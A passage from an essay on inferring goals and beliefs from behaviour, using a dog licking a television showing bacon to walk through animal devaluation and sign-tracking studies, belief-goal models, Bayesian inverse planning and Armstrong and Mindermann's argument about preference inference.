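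Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The earlier action depends on what the rat has learned from experience about the value of the sugar water. The action closest to the reward depends more on *Pavlovian* learning, in which one event comes to signal another regardless of what the animal does. This makes the devaluation test harder to interpret for a dog's licking, which is about as close to food as an action can get.

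### Habits in rats and people

Even the rats that had gone off the food kept pressing a little, and Dickinson suspected that these remaining presses were a habit. In a study Adams published in 1982, some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others made 500. Once they had gone off the food, the rats with 100 presses cut back, but those with 500 pressed just as much as if the food were still good. The extra practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit, though the two would have looked the same to anyone watching the training.

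Butterfill argues that a habitual action is still directed to an outcome, because habits exist to reproduce outcomes that were rewarding before. That seems right about what habits are *for*. But an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants, so it would be odd to call getting a pellet the rat's own goal.

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to get the same result with people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues succeeded in 2009 with 31 participants, who pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they were tired of it. After one day of training, participants pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of them attempts to repeat Tricomi's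 study.

In one of the five experiments, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a rectangle on a screen signalled a shock to the wrist on the same side. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal on that side, but longer practice didn't make this more likely.

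Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of extra training. But most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on, so these teams concluded that one day of training had been enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants could take it home for later, and some may have stopped eating before they were full.

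Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money with 107 students, and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Most students stopped responding for it, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the change. In the two earlier teams' data, people were also more likely to seem habitual if the devaluation hadn't worked well on them.

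This is a good reason to doubt the one-day habits, though it doesn't show that people have no habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people respond habitually when they must answer very fast and purposefully when they have more time. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that measurable habits may take weeks or months of repetition and notes that even the effect of overtraining in rats doesn't always replicate.

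### Changing what the act does

An experimenter can also leave the reward as attractive as ever and change whether the act produces it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had 50 students press keys for points when they saw certain shapes. During training, pressing in a given second earned a reward with a probability of 0.6, and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still paid with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing now paid with a probability of 0.9. The usual measure of how much an act helps is

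ΔP = P(reward if one acts) − P(reward if one doesn't),

which fell from 0.6 to −0.3. Over a test block of 120 seconds, somebody who pressed every second would earn about 72 rewards, and somebody who never pressed would earn about 108.

Nobody warned the students about the change, but most of them noticed. Their pressing fell from about 90% of the seconds to 38% for a shape with 24 blocks of training and 36% for a shape with only six. Two further experiments also found no effect of the extra training. Some students probably kept pressing when it cost them points because they still believed that it worked, rather than out of habit, since the students disagreed widely when they rated whether pressing produced or prevented rewards.

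Rats can be much less flexible. Peter Holland played rats a tone that signalled food, but withheld the food whenever a rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to approach the tray anyway, and so lost food by doing something that looks very purposeful.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, set a similar problem for 40 hungry young chicks. Each chick went into a straight runway with a food cup that it had already learned to eat from. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For the 20 control chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking further than usual. For the other 20, it moved twice as far, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. If one of these chicks stood 8 centimetres from the cup and walked 8 centimetres towards it, the cup retreated 16 centimetres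 and the gap doubled. If the chick instead walked 8 centimetres away, the cup followed by 16 centimetres and caught up.

Over ten days, with ten trials a day, they reached the cup within the one-minute limit on 35% of trials when only the cup moved, compared with 99% for the control chicks. When the walls around the chick moved with the cup, the figures were 22% and 94%.

The chicks in the first of these groups temporarily learned what to do. They headed for a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and then turned and ate. All but one at some point managed four successes in a row from the farthest starting position. But then every chick got worse as they began turning towards the cup too early and chasing it away again. When the walls moved too, half of the chicks never managed four successes in a row even from the nearest starting position.

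The chicks were strong enough to reach the cup and wanted to. Some ran after it so fast that they slipped and fell, and when Hershberger switched the motor off at the end, every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials.

Chick No. 3, one of those with moving walls, found a lasting way round the problem. It stood sideways in the runway and looked at a piece of glitter tape above the cup, then sidestepped until the tape was straight ahead and lowered its head to eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup to one side, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

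Heyes and Dickinson count this kind of persistence as a failure of the belief condition, because an animal that knew what approaching did would stop approaching. Hershberger, who was testing Powers's theory, thought that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger and that a feedback loop automatically turns this intention into steps. Moving the cup twice as far as the chick walked reversed the loop, so every correction made the error bigger. On both accounts, the chick doesn't work out which way to walk. They differ over whether it can still be said to have a goal. Hershberger's account seems closer to ordinary usage here, because a hungry chick chasing a food cup is after food even if it keeps using a method that fails.

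Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food on about 30% of trials, which may have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked, and after a while it stopped. Because it was no longer pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Pecking recovered after trials in which the bird got food *without* pecking. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, pecking should have recovered after pecks that brought food.

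This reply is strong for the pigeon but weaker for the chicks. Hershberger mentions that chicks chasing the cup sometimes snatched a beakful as it receded, so if they believed that chasing would get them food, they weren't entirely wrong. Some also began strolling away from the cup and then suddenly turning to lunge at it, as if it were prey. One wouldn't expect this of a simple reflex, though the strolling may have looked more cunning to Hershberger than it was.

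### Pecking at a signal

The pigeon's pecking is an example of *sign-tracking*, in which an animal approaches and handles a signal of food even though doing so does not produce the food. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov saw it in a dog that was free to move around. When a light bulb that signalled meat powder came on, the dog went up to the bulb and licked it.

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the best-known demonstration. Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit up a disc on the wall, called a key, shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds didn't have to do anything to get the grain, but within 160 trials, 68 of the 70 had pecked the key. Birds in control groups, for which the light didn't come before the food, did not reliably peck it.

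Jenkins and Moore (1973), in *The form of the auto-shaped response with food or water reinforcers*, used high-speed photography, force measurements and judges' ratings of films to study how pigeons pecked. Hungry pigeons pecked a key that signalled grain as if they were eating it, and thirsty pigeons made drinking movements at a key that signalled water. A hungry bird might make eating movements at everything, so Jenkins and Moore also tested birds that were both hungry and thirsty, with one signal for food and another for water in random order. Most of these birds made eating movements at the food signal and drinking movements at the water signal. Lamon and Zeigler (1988), in *Control of pecking response form in the pigeon*, took several detailed measurements and found that only the opening of the beak reliably separated the two kinds of key peck. The same measure separated real eating from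 real drinking.

A bird might have learned these movements from earlier meals, when pecking did bring food. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, ruled this out by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that they never approached or pecked at food or water. The chicks still made feeding movements at a lit key that signalled food and drinking movements at one that signalled water, but made neither when the key signalled sand.

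These experiments are the closest laboratory parallel to Kira's licking, because in both the animal directs eating movements at something that can't be eaten. The pigeons probably didn't mistake the key for water, since a lit disc looks nothing like it. Similarly, Kira might lick the television because frying bacon has often been followed by a scrap of bacon, without believing that there is bacon on the glass or that licking will produce any. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a picture of bacon does look like bacon and may have fooled her.

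Animals also differ in where they go when a signal predicts food. *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* (Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes some rats that go to the signal, such as a lever, and others that go to the place where the food will arrive. A dog that behaved like the second group might hear bacon sizzling on television and run to its bowl. Running to the bowl would look more sensible than licking the screen, but Holland's rats also went to the place where food arrived, even when going there lost them the food.

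### A test for the dog

There is little direct evidence about dogs and televised food. In *Screen interaction behavior in companion dogs*, Donohue, Buesing and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,246 dog owners, mostly in the United States, and 86% said their dog watched screens. Owners often reported excitement, with 78% of dogs approaching the screen and 76% barking or making other sounds. The dogs most often responded to animals on the screen, especially other dogs. Kira's interest in the television is therefore unremarkable. The survey probably overstates how many dogs watch, though, because owners whose dogs ignore the television have less reason to answer it. Owners can also report only what their dogs did, and a dog that approaches a screen may be hungry, curious or alarmed.

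A devaluation test could use dogs that already lick videos of two foods, such as chicken and cheese. Bacon is too salty and fatty to give a dog as much as it wants. Before each session, the experimenter would let the dog eat its fill of one food and then offer it one more piece. If the dog takes the piece, it still wants the food, so its licking in that session would reveal little about whether it was acting from habit. Eating its fill also gives the dog a chance to learn what the food is like on a full stomach.

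The experimenter would then play both videos in random order, with no food in the room, and time the licking. On another day the dog would fill up on the other food. Short sessions would be best, so that the dog doesn't learn that no food follows the videos.

If the dog licks the chicken video less after eating chicken, and the cheese video less after eating cheese, then its licking depends on its current appetite for the food shown. Neither a liking for the taste of glass nor a wish to make its owner laugh can explain that. If the dog licks both videos less, it may just be full or sleepy. If it licks both as much as before, the videos may be triggering a habit or a reflex, though the experimenter would need to check that the dog can tell them apart.

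Even the result that favours a goal leaves sign-tracking open, because a picture that signals chicken may lose its pull on a dog that is full of chicken. To test the belief, the experimenter could put an automatic feeder beside the television. While the dog is hungry, the feeder would drop a piece of chicken after each chicken video, unless the dog had licked the screen. The two tests together have four main results:

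| Licking after the dog fills up on the food shown | Licking when it cancels real food | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stops for good | The dog was licking to get that food |
| Falls | Keeps coming back | The picture attracts the dog as a signal of food |
| Stays the same | Keeps coming back | A habit or a reflex |
| Stays the same | Stops for good | The dog was licking for something else, such as attention, and prefers the chicken |

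The feeder test has a weakness, because it gives the dog a new reason to leave the screen alone. A dog that first licked the screen as a reflex might learn to hold back for the chicken, while one that keeps licking might understand the feeder but be unable to resist. Heyes and Dickinson accept that a negative result may only mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing, so one would want to vary the set-up before concluding that a dog doesn't know what its licking does.

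If the picture attracted Kira only as a signal, it would still be natural to say that she wanted bacon, but wrong to say that she licked the screen in order to get it.

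## What must a model of goal-directed behaviour contain?

Suppose Kira does lick the screen to get bacon. We still couldn't predict the licking from her goal alone, because licking a television doesn't produce bacon. Someone who knew only that she wanted bacon and that there was some in the refrigerator would expect to find her in the kitchen.

*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) distinguishes two ways of predicting what an agent will do. In a *goal-only explanation*, the agent does what brings about its goal in the actual world. In a *belief-goal explanation*, it does what would bring about its goal if its beliefs were true. If Kira wants bacon, and it is in the refrigerator but she believes it is on the screen, a goal-only explanation predicts that she will go to the refrigerator, and a belief-goal explanation predicts that she will go to the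 screen. When an agent's beliefs are true, both give the same prediction, so people can often predict behaviour without noticing which one they are using.

The two come apart in the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists give to young children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to another box. Asked where Sally will look when she returns, young children tend to point to the box that now holds the marble, which is the goal-only answer. (Psychologists dispute whether these children can't imagine a false belief or whether the wording of the question misleads them.)

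McGregor and Chrisley argue that the concept of belief has a more general use than describing people and, by careless extension, dogs. They imagine a scientist who reasons only about physical objects and has no idea that anything has beliefs or goals. They describe an experiment that would push her towards something like both concepts.

### The ball and the blob

The scientist has a blob, one centimetre across, on the floor below a rugged slope. A mechanism releases a ball at the top, and within five seconds the ball drops out of one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart. In over 90% of trials, the blob gets underneath the correct chute within those five seconds. The scientist has no record of its path and knows only where it starts, where it finishes and that it never exceeds a certain speed.

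She wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds, and she can do so by working backwards. Suppose the line dividing the floor runs midway between the chutes, 5 centimetres from each, and the blob's top speed is 2 centimetres a second. The blob can travel at most 4 centimetres in the last two seconds, so if the ball is going to come out on the left, the blob must already be on the left. McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation*, because the scientist infers the middle of the sequence from its beginning, its expected end and the limits on what can happen between them.

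She could instead list every angle and speed at which the mechanism releases the ball, and which way the blob goes for each. The release reliably determines which chute the ball takes. But the slope is so rugged that the list would look random, whereas "the blob ends up under the ball" is short and easy to use.

Working backwards is also possible when the ball and the blob are somewhat unreliable. In an appendix, McGregor and Chrisley suppose that half of the releases are "left" releases, which send the ball left 99% of the time, that the other half send it right 99% of the time, and that the blob finds the correct chute in 90% of trials. On a "left" release, the blob can go right only if the ball goes right or the blob misses the ball. These happen in at most 1% and 10% of all trials, so at most 11% together. Since "left" releases are half of all trials, the blob goes right on at most 22%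 of them and left on at least 78%.

The blob's behaviour so far can be explained without attributing a belief to it. For all the scientist knows, the ball simply attracts the blob. But the slope stands inside a lead-lined box, which hangs from a few cables in a vacuum chamber, and the front of the box closes soon after the ball starts rolling. On one trial, the scientist waits until the front has closed and then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball from the first chute to the second.

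The rule that the blob ends up under the ball now predicts that it will head for the second chute. But the scientist has good reason to expect it to head for the first. It would have done so with the magnet off, and if no effect of the magnet can get through the lead and the vacuum, it must do the same now. McGregor and Chrisley stipulate that the blob does head for the first chute.

To predict the blob's behaviour, the scientist has to keep track of both the actual situation, in which the magnet is on, and a second one, in which the magnet is off but everything that reaches the blob is the same. She predicts that the blob will do whatever would put it under the ball in the second situation. That situation plays the role of a false belief, and being under the ball plays the role of a goal. If several situations would look the same to the blob, she picks the most typical. In Kira's case, whatever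 looked and sizzled like bacon in the past was probably bacon.

Changing the goal can save the goal-only explanation only if the goal varies with what the blob could detect, which is what the notion of belief was meant to capture. Suppose the blob aims to be wherever the ball would have come out if nobody had interfered. That goal fits the trial with the closed box, but it would not fit a trial in which the scientist switches the magnet on while the box is still open and the blob follows the ball to the second chute.

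A better objection is that the argument depends on who is doing the predicting. A scientist who could see a pattern in the releases wouldn't need to mention where the ball ends up. The blob itself must somehow forecast this from the ball's release. McGregor and Chrisley accept this objection and decline to say whether the blob really believes anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position mathematically in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses, though the beliefs may be trivial. In both cases the beliefs belong to the observer's model. The thought experiment therefore shows what a predictor must track, but leaves open what is inside the blob.

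### The wasp in the trap

Leaving out beliefs can also make an observer pick the wrong goal. *Goal-directedness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. It scores explanations on accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. "The wasp wants sugar" scores reasonably well, but "the wasp wants to be in the trap" scores better.

If we assume that a wasp knows what a trap is, a desire to be in the trap explains its behaviour better than a desire for sugar. The wasp flies to the trap, goes in and never comes out, whereas a wasp that wanted sugar and knew about the trap would feed somewhere else. The same kind of assumption would make a chess player who keeps losing to a stronger opponent appear to be trying to lose.

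The post keeps the natural goal and adds constraints on the agent, arranged in layers:

1. The *base model* is the world as the observer describes it. In the wasp's case, it includes the fact that wasps almost never escape from the trap.
2. The *explainer model* is the world as the agent takes it to be. Here the wasp overestimates its chances of flying out again.
3. The goal is to bring food back to the nest, the more nutritious the better.
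4. The agent's knowledge covers what it can tell about its present situation, such as where the nearest food is.
5. The limits on its reasoning determine how well it can work out what to do, given everything above.

The losing chess player's trouble is mostly in the last layer. He knows the rules, can see the whole board and wants to win, but he can't calculate far enough ahead.

In each layer, the default is an agent that gets everything right, and each departure from that makes an explanation more complex. Explaining the wasp's capture takes only one departure, its mistake about getting out. Saying that the wasp wants to be trapped takes none, but we can test that explanation by looking at what else the wasp does. A wasp that wants to be trapped should ignore a dish of sugar water placed beside the trap, enter a trap with no sugar in it, and stay calm once inside.

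An agent's picture of the world can also be too coarse without containing any particular mistake. *Goal-directedness* describes an animal that can't tell sweet berries from poisonous ones. Give the sweet ones a value of 2 and the poisonous ones a value of −100. If a share *p* of the plants is poisonous, then a berry is worth

2(1 − p) − 100p

on average, which is negative once *p* exceeds 2/102, or about one plant in fifty. Above that level, the animal does best to leave all the berries alone. An observer who can tell the plants apart, and watches it walk past perfectly good food, may wrongly conclude that it doesn't like berries.

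### Too many explanations

An observer who may attribute false beliefs can easily explain too much. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Jonathan Bennett (1990) imagines an animal that climbs a tree. Perhaps it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there. For each act, the observer makes up any belief and desire that would have led to it, which Bennett calls the "libertine procedure". This can explain every act, but it can't predict what the animal will do next, because the beliefs and desires assigned for one act have no connection with those assigned for another.

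An observer can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only by assuming something about what it thinks, and vice versa. Bennett avoids this circularity by taking the animal's senses into account. The observer needs a general account of what the animal is likely to believe in each kind of surroundings. The observer also assumes that the animal's desires stay the same, change slowly, or change for visible reasons such as a large meal. The beliefs must then fit the surroundings, the desires must fit each other over time, and both together must fit the behaviour.

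For Kira, this means that an observer can't say she believes there is bacon just because she licked something. The belief has to be tied to the sight and sound of bacon, so the observer must expect her to have it the next time a pan sizzles, unless Kira has learned otherwise since. And if she wants bacon in front of the television at eight o'clock, she should still want it at breakfast.

Bennett also separates mistaken beliefs from slips. An animal may be right about where the food is and what to do, and still miss because its paw slips. Its behaviour would not have achieved the goal even if all its beliefs were true, so the belief-goal principle needs a small correction. The animal does what would be *likely* to achieve its goal, or would come close to achieving it, if its beliefs were true. This correction covers the patient who spills the glass of water, since he is not wrong about where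 his mouth is.

### Reading wants and beliefs from a path

People routinely infer wants and beliefs together, and psychologists have measured how they do it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a hungry student crossing a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit, but the campus has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back to the Korean truck.

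Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck isn't in the animation, but like the absent bacon, it explains the behaviour.

Seventeen people from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part, but the researchers excluded one who hadn't understood the instructions. For each animation, participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers varied the buildings, starting point, trucks present and path, and analysed 73 scenarios.

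They compared these ratings with a computer model of an ideal observer. In the model, the student likes each truck to some degree, slightly dislikes every step he takes, and sees whatever is in his line of sight. He revises his beliefs to match what he sees and usually takes the best next step. The model calculates how probable the observed path would be under each combination of likes and starting beliefs, then uses this to calculate how probable each combination is, given the path. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, had already inferred goals in this way, but with agents who knew everything about their surroundings.

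The researchers also tested three simpler models. The table gives the correlation of each model's answers with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation:

| Model | Wants | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direct cues, such as moving towards a truck | 0.62 | 0.77 |

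A model in which the student always knows the truth can't attribute a false belief to him, so it was bound to do badly on beliefs, where the figure was −0.02. The fall from 0.91 to 0.72 on *wants* is more informative. An observer who gets the student's beliefs wrong also misjudges his taste in food, since a student who knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have had no reason to walk round the building for it.

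The cue-based model matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did. Those ratings alone therefore don't show that people reason about the student's whole situation, and the case for the full model depends on its matching both kinds of rating well.

That case is also narrower than 73 scenarios suggest. The scenarios fall into seven types, and people's ratings of the student's wants hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's predictions for single scenarios had no detectable relation to those ratings. They had also excluded five further scenarios, in which no combination of wants and beliefs would make the path sensible. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier report on the same experiment, included such paths, which accounted for most of the model's largest errors. People had still rated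 the student's wants and beliefs when he took a pointlessly long route, presumably by allowing that he might be confused.

The 2011 report also tested another simplified model, in which the student's beliefs never change, whatever he sees. Its correlations with the ratings were 0.61 for wants and 0.39 for beliefs. Such a student has no good reason to turn round at the corner of the building, so a model must both represent beliefs and allow them to change.

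The experiment shows how people attribute wants and beliefs, but not whether they are right to, because the student was a shape on a screen and had no wants. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are more rational than they are. They also note that the student could be described as going round the building either to get to the Mexican truck or to find out which truck was there. The same ambiguity matters for dogs, since Kira's first lick might be a way of finding out whether the thing on the screen is food.

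### The dog, with invented numbers

The same reasoning works for a dog at a television. The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the evidence adds up. Take three hypotheses about why a dog is licking a picture of bacon:

- It wants bacon and believes that there is some on the screen.
- It wants wet glass.
- The licking is a reflex, which the sight and sound of frying set off.

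Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. An observer then sees the dog do three things. It stops licking when the screen goes dark, it leaves the screen when someone puts real bacon on the floor, and, on another evening with the picture still on, it gives up after several licks that taste of nothing. The table shows the probability of each observation under each hypothesis.

| Observation | Wants bacon | Wants wet glass | Reflex |
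|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when the screen goes dark | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Leaves for real bacon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gives up after tasteless licks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All three multiplied together | 0.648 | 0.001 | 0.090 |

A dog that wants wet glass has little reason to do any of these things, and a reflex would stop in the dark because its trigger would be gone. Real bacon, which has its own smell, might or might not interrupt the reflex, but the reflex should mostly continue even when the licks taste of nothing.

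Bayes' rule turns these figures into probabilities for the hypotheses. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) P(H) over all the hypotheses. Since the three started out equal, it is enough to divide each product by the total, 0.739. That gives about 88% for wanting bacon, 0.1% for wanting wet glass and 12% for a reflex.

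The dark screen nearly eliminates the wet-glass explanation and leaves bacon and reflex level, at about 47% each. The real bacon raises bacon to 64% and lowers reflex to 35%, and the tasteless licks account for the rest of the shift towards bacon. If the dog had kept licking despite the taste, which has probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 under the three explanations, reflex would have reached 68% and bacon would have fallen to 31%.

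The first licks don't help us choose between the three hypotheses. All three were chosen to explain those licks, so each makes them about equally probable, and that probability cancels out when we compare the hypotheses. The wet glass doesn't help either, because licking would wet the glass whatever the reason for it.

The first hypothesis includes a belief as well as a goal, and the result depends on that belief. If an observer uses a goal-only explanation instead, a dog that wants bacon is expected to behave as if it knew that televisions don't contain any, so it would hardly ever lick the screen. Suppose the probability of the first licks is 0.01 under this hypothesis and 0.9 under the other two, with the rest of the table unchanged. The first licks then count heavily against bacon, which ends up with 7%, while the reflex gets 92%. The same behaviour now leads to nearly the opposite conclusion,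 only because the observer's explanation doesn't allow the dog to have a false belief.

A real observer would have better starting probabilities. Dorn's page about Kira also features a video whose title describes her and her siblings as very motivated by food, and nobody has reported a dog that is strongly attracted to damp glass. The choice of hypotheses matters more, because the calculation can only divide belief among explanations that somebody has thought of. If the picture attracts the dog merely as a signal of food, the dog might do the same three things with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Adding this as a fourth hypothesis, with the same starting probability as the others, lowers the probability of the bacon hypothesis to 61%.

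Multiplying the figures also requires the observations to be independent under each hypothesis. If the dog gave up licking only because it was tired that evening, the third observation is not evidence about its goal, and the probability that the goal is bacon goes back to 64%.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett holds that a goal explanation is justified only where no single mechanism explains the same cases, so he would want evidence from other settings before ruling out a reflex. A thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and that explains everything it does, so there is no need to say it aims at 68. Likewise, if a chameleon's tongue shoots out through one simple link between a fly's position and the tongue's movement, then for Bennett the chameleon isn't really pursuing flies.

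By this standard the licking alone is poor evidence, since a single link from frying bacon to the tongue could explain it. The evidence would be much stronger if Kira also came running at the rustle of a packet, nosed at the refrigerator door and stole from the kitchen counter. These acts use different senses and different muscles, and their obvious common feature is that each might lead to food.

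Bennett reports the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's objection that the rule denies goals to any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, few people will feel strongly that thought is guiding it. This reply seems right about thought but less clearly right about goals, because people do say that a snake strikes in order to catch the frog. The rule is still sound as a rule about evidence, because the simpler explanation is harder to sustain when behaviour varies.

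### The parts, and what happens without them

A model that gets cases like these right needs at least five parts. Each omission produces its own kind of error:

| Part | Error if it is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The model can only extend past movements | Nobody foresees that the dog will leave for real bacon |
| Beliefs, and a way for them to change | A mistake looks like a goal | The wasp wants to be trapped |
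| Available actions | Inability looks like indifference | A dog that can't open the refrigerator doesn't want bacon |
| Limits on skill and reasoning | Incompetence looks like a goal | The chess player is trying to lose |
| Side effects, kept apart from the goal | A by-product looks like a goal | The dog wants wet glass |

Observers easily forget to consider which actions are available to an agent because they tend to assume it can do what they can. The goal-only explanation implies that Kira would go to the refrigerator, but she has no hands to open it, and the most she could do there is bark until Katlin came. In the ball-and-blob experiment, the prediction for the third second depended entirely on how fast the blob could move. What an agent *thinks* it can do also matters. The wasp goes into the trap because it thinks it can fly out again, and a chess player who has never heard of castling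 won't castle, however much it would help.

The first two parts are harder to separate than the table suggests. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute a goal and a believed environment jointly to a system. In their mathematical framework, the system acts to maximise the probability that it succeeds at least once, and it may never find out whether it has. They prove that an observer can always treat such a system as updating its beliefs both on what it senses and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet.

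Ordinary cases work the same way. A woman posts a letter to a friend and can't find out whether it arrived. If it did, nothing else she does will matter, so her best plan is the one for the case where it got lost. If sending a second letter has no downside, she should send one. Someone watching her could conclude that she believes the first letter got lost, when she thinks it probably arrived. Beliefs inferred from behaviour may therefore partly reflect the goal. McGregor and colleagues add that the rule for updating can fail when a system has too little memory, and that such a system may even do best by acting at random. An observer who ignores the memory limit could mistake that randomness for the lack of a goal.

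A model should include side effects but keep them separate from the goal. The student on the campus gets tired from walking, which is neither what he wants nor a means to his lunch, but it affects which way he goes. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty for walking, their model lost most of its ability to infer the student's beliefs, because a long detour was no longer evidence of how much he hoped to find at the end of it. A side effect that the agent minds therefore has to be included as a penalty. One that it doesn't mind should play no part in predicting what the agent does next, but is still worth predicting. Kira presumably doesn't mind the wet glass, for example, but Katlin will have to wipe it off.

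## Can behaviour alone settle what the purpose is?

A model that includes beliefs and limits on skill, as well as a goal, can explain why Kira the dog licks a television, but it allows too many explanations. Perhaps she wants bacon and thinks the bacon on the screen is real. Or perhaps she hates bacon and is trying to avoid it, but is very bad at doing so. Nobody believes the second explanation, but it's surprisingly hard to say what in her behaviour rules it out.

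An observer can account for any behaviour without mentioning mistakes, by declaring that the system's goal is to do exactly what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrates this with a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

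### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into mathematics. They split an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a *policy*, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. An explanation fits if

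p(R) = π.

The planner p contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees at most the policy π, and has to infer both p and the reward function R from it. If there are no restrictions on the planner, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever R is.

Suppose a dog licks the television when it shows bacon and walks away when the screen is dark. The table gives three reward functions for this dog, each paired with a different planner.

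| Situation | Action | Rational dog | Anti-rational dog | Dog with no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon on screen | Lick (what it does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bacon on screen | Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark screen | Lick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark screen | Walk away (what it does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The rational dog chooses the action with the higher number, so it licks the bacon and leaves the dark screen. The anti-rational dog has the opposite wants but always chooses the lower number. Since −1 is lower than 0, it does the same. The dog with no goal values nothing and follows a fixed rule.

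Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last two dogs can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour contains enough information to work out the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each explanation in the table consists of the policy plus a line or two, such as "give 1 for doing what the policy says", so all three are about as short as an explanation that fits the behaviour can be.

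By the same reasoning, every sensible explanation has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If a dog's behaviour fits the explanation that it wants bacon and pursues it fairly well, an observer can put one minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. The new explanation is that the dog wants to avoid bacon and pursues that aim fairly badly. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the explanation's length.

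These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, like reversing a sign, take little space. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation of a human being would be much longer than the silly ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits affected what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

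The explanation that the dog has no goal is a weaker alternative than it seems. If the shortest way to describe the dog's behaviour is "it does what a dog that wants bacon would do", then anyone who says the dog has no goal still has to use that description, which specifies the goal in full, and then add that the dog doesn't have it.

The mirror image matters to anyone who hopes to help the dog, so it would be wrong to dismiss it in the same way. Both versions predict the same behaviour, but an owner who believed the dog was trying to avoid bacon would keep bacon out of its reach. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to such helpers. If a helper assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some set of wants for which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

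### What can break the tie

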